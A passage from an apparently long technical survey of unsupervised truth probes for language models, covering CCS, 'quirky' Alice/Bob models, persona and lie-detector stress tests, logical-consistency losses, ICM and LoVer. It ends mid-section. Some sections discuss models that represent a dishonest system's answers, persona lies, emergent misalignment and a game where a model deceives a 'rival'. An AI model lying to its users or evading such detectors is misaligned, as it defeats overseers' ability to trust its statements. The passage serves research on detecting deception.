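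If there are only a few such features, a researcher could list them all by finding one, then repeatedly searching for another that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with those already found. Burns imagined that choosing the right one would take one to three more bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, seemed manageable to him.

Burns suggested ways to obtain those bits without labels, such as using questions too hard for people. A harder case is a model that represents both its own belief and what a dishonest AI system would say, where the system lies whenever the two disagree. Burns proposed that a simulation of this system would have to keep track of its lies, so the lies should be easier to predict from the activations behind the dishonest answers than from those behind the honest answers. He presented this as a rough sketch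 and had not tested it.

Searching for uncorrelated features could miss the truth. Suppose the first feature found is popular opinion, which agrees with the truth on 90% of questions. If the truth and popular opinion are each "Yes" on half of the questions, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a search that allows only uncorrelated features would exclude the truth. Allowing some correlation would help, but the list could then fill up with slightly different versions of the same viewpoint.

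Farquhar, Varma and their colleagues expect many truth-like features instead of a few. In a post about their paper, they estimate a 70% chance that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general won't be directly helpful.

The two sides may partly be counting different things. A model could have the capacity to represent thousands of viewpoints, as Farquhar's team expects, but activate only a few on any given question, as Burns expects. The number that matters for a probe is how many viewpoints can be read from the activations in its training contexts.

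### Alice and Bob in the quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* considers three possibilities:

- A character's knowledge is readable only when the character is present. Truth might then be missing from the activations when an unreliable character speaks.
- Every character's knowledge is readable in every context. Truth is then always available, but so are its rivals.
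- Only truth, or the views of a few typical characters, is readable in every context, and the model adjusts its output to suit the speaker. This "chameleon" hypothesis is closest to what Burns expected.

The researchers fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets to test how knowledge carries over between characters. The resulting 96 "quirky" models answer correctly for "Alice" and follow a wrong rule for "Bob". In one dataset, Bob places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. In another, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

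The researchers trained probes on Alice's examples and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's contexts. In the harder test, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

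| Probe | Alice to Bob | Easy Alice to hard Bob | All examples to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs (uses labels) | 89% | 75% | – |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| CRC-TPC | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The first two columns show that a probe trained while Alice answers can still detect the right answer while Bob gives the wrong one. Probes trained on Bob's answers also didn't simply switch to the model's correct answers when Alice spoke. This may mean that Bob's view remained readable too, which would make it a viewpoint that stays fixed when the speaker changes. But Bob's rules are simple properties, such as longitude, that a model could represent without any notion of Bob.

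The supervised probes often followed the current speaker's answers in later layers. CCS and CRC-TPC, which don't use labels, had the advantage of rarely doing so. Their performance on Bob's examples was also predictable from their performance on Alice's, but it was fairly low on Alice's already.

Researchers can train label-free methods on Alice's and Bob's examples together, including questions nobody can answer, but the last column shows that this made the methods much worse. The extra data added both a second speaker and harder questions, so the result doesn't show which caused the decline. It does show that mixing speakers without penalizing inconsistency between them isn't enough.

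The wording may also have contributed. Four of the datasets ask questions such as "Does Bob think that Lima is in the Northern hemisphere?", which literally ask for Bob's view. In a separate test on Mistral 7B, the researchers used varied texts that all ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. For probes trained on all the examples, this raised the gap recovered from 23% to 39% for CCS and from 35% to 67% for CRC-TPC. The new texts differed in other ways too, but the improvement is what we would expect if asking for someone's view were part of the problem.

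### Does role-play change what a model represents as true?

Bob's errors come from fine-tuning on a narrow rule, whereas a historical figure or a conspiracy theorist has many connected beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

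They made Llama 3.3 70B adopt these personas in several ways, from describing the persona in the prompt to fine-tuning. They then scored statements with probes trained on labelled true and false statements, using a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If the model came to represent Darwin's errors as true, those errors should score closer to 1.

Prompts, in-context examples and fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers all changed what the model said but had little effect on these scores. Open Character Training, a more elaborate method that also trains the model on the persona's descriptions of itself, changed the scores more. For comparison, the team included a model with emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour (here, harmful medical advice) had made it misbehave more broadly. The table also shows how often each model defended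 a false claim when challenged and how often it relied on one to answer a related question.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it uses different statements. It shows the rise in probe score for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

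In the first row, the errors of the persona's era scored 0.43 after training on in-character answers. This was a rise of only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before training. The probe scored these claims well above ordinary falsehoods even without role-play, perhaps because it partly tracks how plausible a claim sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

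Still, the results offer some support for requiring equal scores when a prompt changes the speaker, since such changes seem to leave the representation of truth largely intact. The requirement is riskier across models trained to have different characters. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction, and the cosine between the old and new directions was only about 0.58.

### Lie detectors and false personas

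Even if a model has a stable representation of truth, a given probe may not detect it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on false statements that models generate while playing characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from *Harry Potter*. The dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models to questions that the default assistant answers correctly and the character answers wrongly.

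In the basic test, the true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones follow a persona prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers' stricter test puts both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built tests in which the true answer is the less probable one, contradicts what a character privately believes, or breaks an instruction. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the probes.

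| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Against a private belief | Against an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard truth probe | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Asks "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The standard probe was trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish words, half of them negated. The new probe's training data also includes statements about chemical elements and questions accompanied by an instruction to give the wrong answer. On those questions, the true answer is improbable and violates the instruction, so a probe that detects probability or obedience gets them wrong.

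Most of the improvement in AUROC from 0.628 to 0.980 came from adapting the standard probe to chat. Training it on the same statements in a chat format, and reading the activation at the end of the model's turn, raised its AUROC to 0.899. These additions matter most when truth conflicts with an instruction. In that case, the adapted probe ranked nearly every pair of answers in the wrong order, while the new probe ranked every pair correctly.

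All of these probes are supervised or rely on prompts written to contrast honesty with deception, and none is CCS. But CCS could plausibly track obedience instead of truth too. If an instruction says to answer "Yes" to some questions and "No" to others, exactly one half of each contrast pair obeys it, just as exactly one half is true. von Klinski and colleagues needed the right answers to write their instructions, but a label-free version could present each question once with an instruction to answer "Yes" and once with an instruction to answer "No". It could then penalise the probe for changing its score, since switching the instruction changes which answer is obedient but not which is true.

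The new probe did worst on fictional characters, where it is least clear what should count as true, since a claim can be false in reality but true in the character's world. In the study, only the default assistant's view counts as true. These tests probably don't cover every rival, either. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" was almost perfect in the tests for probability, private belief and obedience, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

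## Entailment, conjunction and other logical relations

Rewording a question or changing its speaker doesn't connect it with any other question, so a probe can still sort questions by properties such as topic or popular belief. Logical relations link the truth of different claims. For example, if "Rex is a poodle" is true, so is "Rex is a dog", and a researcher can rely on this without knowing anything about Rex.

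### Entailment runs one way

Claim A entails claim B if B is true in every possible situation where A is true. A researcher can then require the probe's scores to satisfy p(A) ≤ p(B), but not p(A) = p(B), because B may be true when A is false. For example, "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", but if Rex is a beagle, only the second claim is true. A loss term for p(A) = p(B) would then penalise a perfect truth probe.

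If A entails B, a suitable loss is max{0, p(A) − p(B)}². The loss is 0 if "poodle" scores 0.3 and "dog" scores 0.9, and 0.36 if the scores are swapped. It is also 0 for a probe that gives every text the same score, so entailment is useful only alongside other conditions, such as negation consistency and confidence.

Some nuisance features also obey entailment. For example, "The tower is between 300 and 350 metres tall" entails "The tower is between 200 and 400 metres tall", and the same holds for any range inside a wider one. A probe that scores wider ranges higher satisfies every entailment of this kind, regardless of the tower's actual height.

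### Conjunction, disjunction and modus ponens

Conjunction, disjunction and modus ponens each put limits on a probe's scores. A conjunction joins two claims with "and", and a disjunction joins them with "or". Modus ponens lets us infer B from A and "if A then B".

| Relation | Limit on the scores |
|---|---|
| A entails B | p(A) ≤ p(B) |
| Conjunction | p(A) + p(B) − 1 ≤ p(A and B) ≤ the smaller of p(A) and p(B) |
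| Disjunction | the larger of p(A) and p(B) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ p(A) + p(B) |
| Modus ponens | p(B) ≥ p(A) + p(if A then B) − 1 |

Conjunction and disjunction also satisfy an equation, p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B), which gives the loss

[p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B)]².

These rules can exclude features that survive negation and rewording. Suppose a probe outputs "Yes" for every question that mentions an animal and "No" for all others. It outputs "Yes" for "Are dolphins mammals?" and "No" for "Is Paris in France?", but "Yes" for "Are dolphins mammals and is Paris in France?", which breaks the rule for "and". A probe that outputs "Yes" only if every part of the question is about animals satisfies that rule but breaks the one for "or". To satisfy both, a topic probe would have to treat "and" and "or" differently, as a probe that tracks truth would.

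### Which end means "true"

CCS sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues point out in an appendix that conjunctions can identify the true group. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false. Their conjunction must be false and their disjunction true, so the group that contains the conjunction is the false one. Two statements from the same group don't help, because their conjunction falls into that group whether both are true or both are false.

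This works because reversing every truth value turns "and" into "or" and vice versa. A reversed probe labels "A and B" true whenever it labels at least one of the two claims true, which is the rule for "or". The rule for negation stays the same under reversal, so it can't distinguish a probe from its reverse.

The method can work with an imperfect probe. If a probe classifies each conjunction correctly only 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 101 mixed pairs gives the right answer about 98% of the time. But the mistakes may not be independent. If the word "and" shifts every activation in the same direction, that alone could put all the conjunctions in one group. Comparing each conjunction with the disjunction of the same two statements is a useful check, since the disjunction should be in the other group.

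Burns et al. suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify which end of a feature means "yes", provided that the model can handle conjunctions. This would not show that the feature represents truth. If the probe has found one person's opinions instead, conjunctions will only show which statements that person accepts.

### From 256 labelings to four

To see how much logic adds, take two unrelated claims, A and B. There are four possible states of the world: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. A sentence built from A and B with "and", "or" and "not" is either true or false in each state. If we treat sentences that are true in the same states as equivalent, there are 2⁴ = 16 sentences, including one that is always true and one that is always false. They form eight pairs, each containing a sentence and its negation.

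| Relations required | Labelings of the 16 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | 65,536 |
| Negation | 256 |
| Negation and entailment | 12 |
| Negation, entailment and conjunction | 4 |

The negation constraint leaves one free choice for each of the 8 pairs, so it allows 2⁸ = 256 labelings. Full logical coherence allows one labeling for each state of the world, because the state determines the truth value of all 16 sentences.

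Eight of the 12 labelings in the third row are incoherent. One of them labels A true, B true and "A and B" false, which breaks the rule for conjunction but no entailment. A reasonable but uncertain model could still produce it. If the model gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the three states in which at least one of A and B is true, then A and B each have a probability of 2/3, while "A and B" has 1/3. Rounding these to 0 or 1 gives the incoherent labeling. A researcher should therefore apply the rules to a probe's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no answers.

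The effect grows quickly with the number of claims. Three unrelated claims generate 256 sentences, and the negation rule alone allows 2¹²⁸ labelings of them, about 3 × 10³⁸. Only eight of these are coherent, so a labeling chosen at random would almost certainly fail.

Any coherent labeling satisfies the logical constraints, even a false one. Let A be "The Earth is flat" and B be "The Moon landings were fake". Of the four coherent labelings, one is correct and another matches the beliefs of someone who accepts both claims. Logical constraints can't rule out either one, because each describes a way the world could have been. This supports Farquhar's doubts about adding more consistency conditions.

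Compound sentences do not favour any set of answers to unrelated questions, since each set determines exactly one coherent labeling of all the compounds. They exclude only probes that handle "and" or "or" wrongly, including the reversed truth probe. Logical links between the claims themselves also rule out some sets of answers. If A is "Rex is a poodle" and B is "Rex is a dog", A cannot be true while B is false, so only three of the four labelings are coherent.

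### Probabilities instead of truth values

Hänni proposed searching for a feature that is coherent under all the inference rules of a logical theory, whereas CCS uses only negation. To turn modus ponens into a loss, he suggested reading it as the claim that at least one of A, "A implies B" and "not B" is false. If every score is 0 or 1, the product of the three must then be 0.

He was unsure how best to extend this to intermediate scores. One difficulty is that a loss that pushes the product of the scores for A, "not B" and "A implies B" to zero would penalise some coherent probabilities. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, and let A be "The number is even" and B be "The number is six". Then A has a probability of 1/2, "not B" has 5/6, and "A implies B", read as "not A, or B", has 2/3. These probabilities are coherent, but their product is about 0.28.

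His probabilistic version avoids this problem. A set of scores is coherent if some probability distribution over possible worlds would produce all of them. In its standard form, this requires that sentences true by logic alone score 1, that contradictions score 0, and that

p(A) = p(A and B) + p(A and not B).

The squared difference between the score for A and the sum of the scores for "A and B" and "A and not B" can be used as a loss. For example, if those scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, the difference is 0.2 and the loss is 0.04.

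The equation excludes the trivial CCS solution in which every text scores 0.5, because 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5. But it still allows a probe that uses no facts and scores every simple claim 0.5, every conjunction of two unrelated claims 0.25 and every disjunction of them 0.75. A probe could also score ranges by their width alone. If it treats all heights up to 1,000 metres as equally likely, it gives a 200-metre range within them a probability of 0.2, and these probabilities obey every rule. The search for a probe therefore still needs to reward confidence.

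### The trouble with "if"

Hänni's version needs sentences that have a definite logical form, but ordinary conditionals don't have one. He notes that "B, conditional on A", "A and B" and "A implies B" are hard to tell apart in natural language. In one example, he supposes that France's present king is bald, then states that this king has no hair. Since there is no such king, it is unclear whether the second statement is true, false or something else.

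With the die, the three readings of "If the number is even, it is six" have different probabilities.

| Reading | Probability |
|---|---|
| B, given that A is true | 1/3 |
| A and B | 1/6 |
| Not A, or B | 2/3 |

A loss that equates the score of an "if" sentence with that of "not A, or B" is correct only for the last reading. The modus ponens inequality, p(B) ≥ p(A) + p(if A then B) − 1, is safer because it holds on all three readings, but it is often a weak constraint. In this example, its right-hand side is negative on the first two readings, so any probability p(B) satisfies it.

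Hänni hoped that models might have a separate feature for each reading. Because of such ambiguities, he also suggested using only selected rules and sentences, such as claims that a famous building's height lies in a certain range, combined with "and" and "or".

### Premises and hypotheses

*Truth-value judgment in language models* examines how truth probes respond to related statements in the same prompt. Each prompt contains one or more premises followed by a hypothesis that they support or contradict. One dataset, SNLI, uses descriptions of pictures. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet". The other, EntailmentBank, uses school science questions. For example, premises about New York's location and its winter support the hypothesis that December has the shortest days and contradict the hypothesis that June does.

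The researchers tested CCS and a new variant that looks for a boundary across which the two halves of each contrast pair mirror each other. The variant converges more reliably and otherwise behaves much like CCS. They compared both with supervised probes, training each with and without premises. The table gives results for Llama-2-7b on EntailmentBank, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The last column compares the average effect of unrelated premises with that of relevant ones, so 1 means both changed the score equally.

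| Probe | Premises in training | Accuracy (%) | Score, supporting premises | Score, contradicting premises | Effect of unrelated premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS variant | no | 63 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| CCS variant | yes | 87 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | no | 93 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 96 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | no | 89 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
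| Difference in means | yes | 89 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Without premises, hypotheses scored about 0.5 on average. Relevant premises moved the scores in the right direction for every probe, even those trained without premises. But unrelated premises moved the scores more than half as far as relevant ones did, and sometimes farther than relevant ones. Researchers could therefore also test whether a probe ignores unrelated premises, since adding "Four children are playing in some water" to a question about New York shouldn't change the answer.

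The results also show that when a premise A comes before a claim B in a prompt, the probe's output for B is something like the probability of B given A. To apply p(A) ≤ p(B), a researcher should therefore put A and B in separate prompts.

When a prompt labels a premise incorrect, a model could either accept that label or rely on its own assessment of the premise. The paper measures departures from both behaviours, because no probe that responds to premises can satisfy both. In later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B leaned more towards accepting the label than the original did.

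In another experiment, the researchers shifted Llama-2-13b's representation of a premise towards "false" along a probe's direction, then used the same direction to score the hypothesis. The probability of supported hypotheses fell by at most about ten percentage points, while that of contradicted ones rose. These directions therefore seem to play some part in the model's inferences, which is encouraging for a search that relies on relations between statements.

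*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared truth directions with and without context across four models and four datasets. The directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in middle layers, so a logical loss that compares bare statements with statements in context is more likely to work in the middle layers.

### Rankings

Comparisons also create logical relations. If Russia is larger than Canada and Canada is larger than Brazil, then Russia is larger than Brazil. This property, called transitivity, connects many questions at once. Eight countries make 28 pairs, so there are 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways to say which country in each pair is larger. Only 40,320 of these correspond to a consistent ranking.

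Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted CCS to such tasks. Besides using CCS on questions about pairs, they gave the model one text per item, such as "The size of Canada is", followed by a blank. A linear probe turned each activation into a score, and the team compared several losses for training it:

- The original CCS loss treats the scores of two items as if they belonged to a statement and its negation.
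- A margin loss requires any two items to differ by at least a fixed amount, in either direction.
- A triplet loss takes three items and requires one of them to be clearly closer to the second than to the third, or the reverse.
- A listwise loss assigns all the items to different ranks together.

The six datasets included countries ordered by size, adjectives ordered by intensity and product reviews ordered by how favourable they are. The triplet loss worked best on average. The probes outperformed prompting on two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and did at least as well as prompting on MPT-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters.

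The team designed the listwise loss to prevent circular rankings, but sorting items by a single score can't produce one, whatever loss the probe was trained with. This may be why the listwise loss had no clear advantage. The comparison suggests that how a loss spaces the items out matters more than whether it explicitly enforces transitivity.

Transitivity has the same weakness as logical coherence. A ranking of countries by population is just as transitive as a ranking by area, and reversing a ranking keeps it transitive. Stoehr and colleagues counted a ranking and its reverse as the same, so their pairwise accuracy could never fall below 50%. They argue that Farquhar's criticism affects their method less because they are mainly interested in predictive performance. That is reasonable if the goal is a useful ranking that can be checked, but it doesn't help identify which quantity the probe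 has found.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization, the method of Wen and colleagues, combines logic with a much richer kind of consistency. It isn't a probe. It searches for labels for a set of examples, using the model's own output probabilities, and then trains the model on those labels. A set of labels scores

U = α × P − I.

P stands for mutual predictability. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label when shown all the other examples with their labels. I is the number of logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between P and I.

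The logical rules are simple. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem, or to the same question about a common misconception, can't both be true. In comparisons of two replies, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new labels if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps them anyway, which helps it escape poor early choices, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Labelling took two to four such steps per example on average.

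The separate repair step is important because the formula gives contradictions little weight. The researchers usually began with α = 50, so an increase of only 0.02 in the total log probability can offset one unit of penalty. They found that maximising U without repairs still left many contradictions.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two make the same comparison between hacking a program's tests and writing correct code. Logical consistency requires opposite labels within each pair, which allows four labelings. Mutual predictability is highest for the one that calls honesty and correct code more harmless, because both labels fit the model's concept of harmlessness. The meaning of "harmless" also determines which statements the model should label "true", so the method doesn't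 share the sign problem of CCS.

Removing the logical rules lowered accuracy only moderately on common misconceptions, but on comparisons of replies it made the search almost always give every example the same label. The team concludes that mutual predictability is the most important part of the method and that the logical rules mainly prevent this failure. They also suggest that mutual predictability enforces many probabilistic relations too complicated to write down as rules.

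*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this kind of method works. It uses "coherence" to mean the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to a set of its own answers, which is a broader notion than freedom from contradiction. The paper shows that maximising coherence acts as regularisation, a preference for simple solutions that prevents overfitting, with the pretrained model determining what counts as simple. According to its main theorem, self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. This suggests that self-improvement could fail by favouring a popular set of misconceptions over the truth, if the pretrained model assigns the misconceptions a higher probability.

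### One right answer among several

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, applied several logical relations to a probe. Their method, LoVer, chooses among solutions that a model has written to the same problem. It adds "This is a true answer" or "This is a false answer" to each solution and trains a small neural network on the activations, with losses for three relations:

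- **Negation** is the CCS loss for the two versions of each solution.
- **Same answer** requires solutions that reach the same final answer to have equal scores.
- **Exactly one answer** requires the scores of the different final answers to add up to one. An extra penalty stops the probe from spreading the score evenly among them.

The team removed each relation in turn. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy in percent on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions). "Sum" means choosing the final answer whose solutions have the highest total score, and "best" means choosing the answer of the highest-scoring solution.

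| Relations used | GSM8K, sum | GSM8K, best | MMLU-Pro, sum | MMLU-Pro, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 53.1 | 50.4 | 41.8 | 40.4 |
| Without negation | 51.8 | 34.8 | 40.1 | 37.4 |
| Without same answer | 52.8 | 44.2 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| Without exactly one answer | 50.0 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 35.4 |

The "best" columns are the better test of the probe, because adding up scores also favors answers that the model gives often. Choosing the most frequent answer was right 43.8% of the time on GSM8K and 41.1% on MMLU-Pro. The relation between different answers contributed most to the "best" score on MMLU-Pro and second most on GSM8K, where negation contributed most.

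Without the relation between answers, the probe tended to score every "true answer" text 1 and every "false answer" text 0. CCS prevents this by centring the two halves separately. In LoVer, the relation between answers prevents it by requiring their scores to add up to one, so several different answers can't all score 1.

The same-answer relation added little, except to the "best" score on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be partly wrong, since a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The relation between different answers is also wrong for some problems, because it assumes that at least one solution is right. They found that this held for at most about 91% of GSM8K problems when the model Qwen2.5 wrote ten solutions to each. For the rest, a perfect truth probe would give every answer 0 and have a loss of 1.

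With all three relations and summed scores, LoVer reached about 95% of the accuracy of a supervised version, averaged over models and datasets. This is good evidence that relations between answers can improve a label-free search. It doesn't show that the probe has found truth, because a feature for "the answer that most people would give" also selects exactly one answer.

### Do models represent compound sentences?

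Using any of these relations assumes that a model's representation of truth at least roughly obeys logic. *Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether we should expect this, because people aim to represent one coherent world, while a language model learns from texts that contradict each other. The paper also finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to believe something to a certain degree. Still, a probe needs only a feature that is coherent in practice, which experiments can test for, whether or not models ought to be coherent.

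Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained supervised probes on simple statements and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of statements about the same topics. On Llama-3.1-8B, every probe did better than chance on all six topics. Disjunctions were clearly harder than conjunctions for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) also found that probes trained on simple statements transferred to "and" and "or" sentences. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at layer 16, two layers later than on simple statements, perhaps because combining the parts takes further processing.

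Transfer of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the model doesn't interpret "and" or "or", and the probe reads only the sum of the two parts' truth values, counting +1 for true and −1 for false.

| Parts | Sum | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | true | true |
| One true | 0 | false | true |
| Both false | −2 | false | false |

A probe that only adds the truth values of A and B would score every true conjunction above every false one, and every true disjunction above every false one. Its AUROC would be 1 on each set, even though it gives "A and B" and "A or B" the same score. A logical loss requires the model to distinguish the two when exactly one part is true. So does Burns's method for finding which group is true, which relies entirely on these mixed pairs. The most informative test would therefore change only the connective in mixed pairs and check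 whether the score is higher with "or" than with "and".

More complicated sentences are a clearer problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes trained on simple statements about cities transferred well to conjunctions of two such statements. The probes also worked on claims that exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country, which are equivalent to conjunctions. But they did much worse on claims that exactly two of five cities are in a country, each of which is equivalent to a disjunction of ten conjunctions, one for each pair of cities. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the two-city claims had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city claims, while a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. The decline began with lists of three cities.

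Arithmetic showed a similar pattern, with probes separating true from false equations with one operation but doing much worse with two or three. The models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models may represent longer combinations better. For models of this size, a researcher would do best to use compounds of two familiar claims, because on longer ones a logical loss could penalise the truth direction for computations the model never completed.

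## Combining transformations and checking the result

No single transformation rules out every nuisance feature, so a researcher usually needs several. One way to choose them has five steps:

1. List the nuisance features that the data probably contain, such as topic, wording or an opinion in the prompt.
2. For each feature, find a transformation that affects it differently from truth.
3. Check that the transformation has the expected effect on truth for every kind of claim in the data.
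4. Vary the transformations independently, so that every combination occurs equally often.
5. Train the probe, then test whether it has learned any of the listed features instead of truth.

### Which transformation rules out which feature

Suppose that every text contains a claim followed by "Yes" or "No", and that a probe tracks one nuisance feature instead of truth. A topic probe might accept every claim about animals and reject all others. An answer-word probe accepts every claim, a polarity probe accepts affirmative claims and rejects negated ones, and a speaker probe accepts whatever the person named in the prompt believes. The table shows which transformations would expose each probe, based on reasoning from these definitions rather than published results.

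| Transformation | Answer word | Wording | Polarity | Template | Topic | Speaker's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "Yes" and "No" | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Insert "not" | ruled out | ruled out | survives | ruled out | ruled out | survives |
| Reword the claim | survives | ruled out | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Change the template | survives | survives | survives | ruled out | survives | survives |
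| Change the speaker | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives | ruled out |
| Join claims with "and" and "or" | survives | mostly ruled out | mostly ruled out | survives | mostly ruled out | survives |

Swapping the answer word exposes none of these probes, because each gives opposite scores to the two halves of a contrast pair. Changing the speaker works only for claims on which the speakers disagree. Joining two claims with "and" or "or" helps with features that can differ between the claims, unless the probe treats the two connectives differently. The table has no column for popular belief because none of these transformations would expose a probe that tracks it.

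Most of the transformations in the table don't rule out a polarity probe, but centring can. Let t be +1 if the claim is true without its "not" and −1 if it is false, let m be +1 for an affirmative claim and −1 for a negated one, and let e be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". The truth of the whole text is then the product t·m·e, while the polarity probe follows m·e. If half of the claims contain "not", m·e averages zero over the "Yes" texts and over the "No" texts, so the usual centring of those two groups doesn't remove polarity. Centring each of the four combinations of polarity and answer separately does remove it, because m·e is constant within each combination, and truth remains as long as t varies there.

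A probe can also track topic in combination with other properties. If s is +1 for animals and −1 for everything else, the product sme changes sign with "not" and with the answer word, just as truth does. A probe for this product would accept affirmative claims about animals and negated claims about other subjects. Adding a second truth-reversing transformation therefore doesn't rule out topic-based probes, but they must combine three properties instead of two. Models probably represent three-way combinations more weakly, though nobody has measured how much this helps.

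### A design with 19,200 texts

Suppose a researcher collects 200 comparisons, such as "Lake Erie is deeper than Lake Huron". Comparisons are convenient because changing "is" to "is not" always turns a true claim into a false one, and a false claim into a true one. The researcher can also make about half of the claims true, without knowing the answers, by tossing a coin to decide which lake comes first in each.

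The researcher writes each claim with and without "not", in three wordings, and puts it in four templates, with two speakers and two answers:

200 claims × 2 polarities × 2 answers × 3 wordings × 4 templates × 2 speakers = 19,200 texts.

Each claim appears in 96 texts, and 48 of them are true whatever the right answer is. People need to check only 200 × 2 × 3 = 1,200 sentences because software can add the rest.

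The full crossing also makes centring safer. Each of the 96 combinations of polarity, answer, wording, template and speaker contains all 200 claims exactly once. Subtracting each combination's average removes any effect of these factors that is the same for every claim, but it can't remove truth unless nearly all the claims are true or nearly all are false.

That balance matters in practice. Canavan and colleagues tested whether several methods could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, every method trained on them had an AUROC of 0.75 or less. A probe trained on a separate, easier task reached 0.87 on the larger of two Llama models.

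The 19,200 texts contain only 200 independent claims, so the researcher should split the data into training and test sets by claim. If versions of one claim appear in both sets, a probe can do well by recognising the claim. With 50 test claims, guessing would score about 56% on average if the researcher tried both signs of the probe and reported the higher accuracy.

### A speaker who is always right

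A single accidental correlation can make this design fail. Suppose each prompt gives the opinion of either Alice or Bob, who disagree about every claim, and the researcher has copied Alice's opinions from an encyclopedia. Then Alice is always right, so Bob is always wrong.

| Right answer | Speaker | Speaker's opinion | Agree with Alice, disagree with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Alice | Yes | Yes |
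| Yes | Bob | No | Yes |
| No | Alice | No | No |
| No | Bob | Yes | No |

The rule in the last column gives the right answer in all 19,200 texts. It also satisfies every relation in the design, including the one for changing the speaker. Even a complete set of labels couldn't distinguish this rule from truth, so a probe might learn it and then fail on the first claim that Alice gets wrong.

Choosing Alice's opinions by coin toss breaks the correlation and requires no labels. She will then be right about roughly half of the 200 claims, usually between 86 and 114. But the rule still gives the same answer whichever speaker appears, so it remains a surviving feature, and a label-free probe could find it if it were conspicuous enough.

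Showing each speaker with both opinions removes the correlation between speaker and opinion, but it doubles the data to 38,400 texts. Using one speaker throughout, who accepts the claim in one version and rejects it in the other, also removes the correlation and keeps the total at 19,200.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used supervised probes to study this kind of overlap in a controlled game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the answer.

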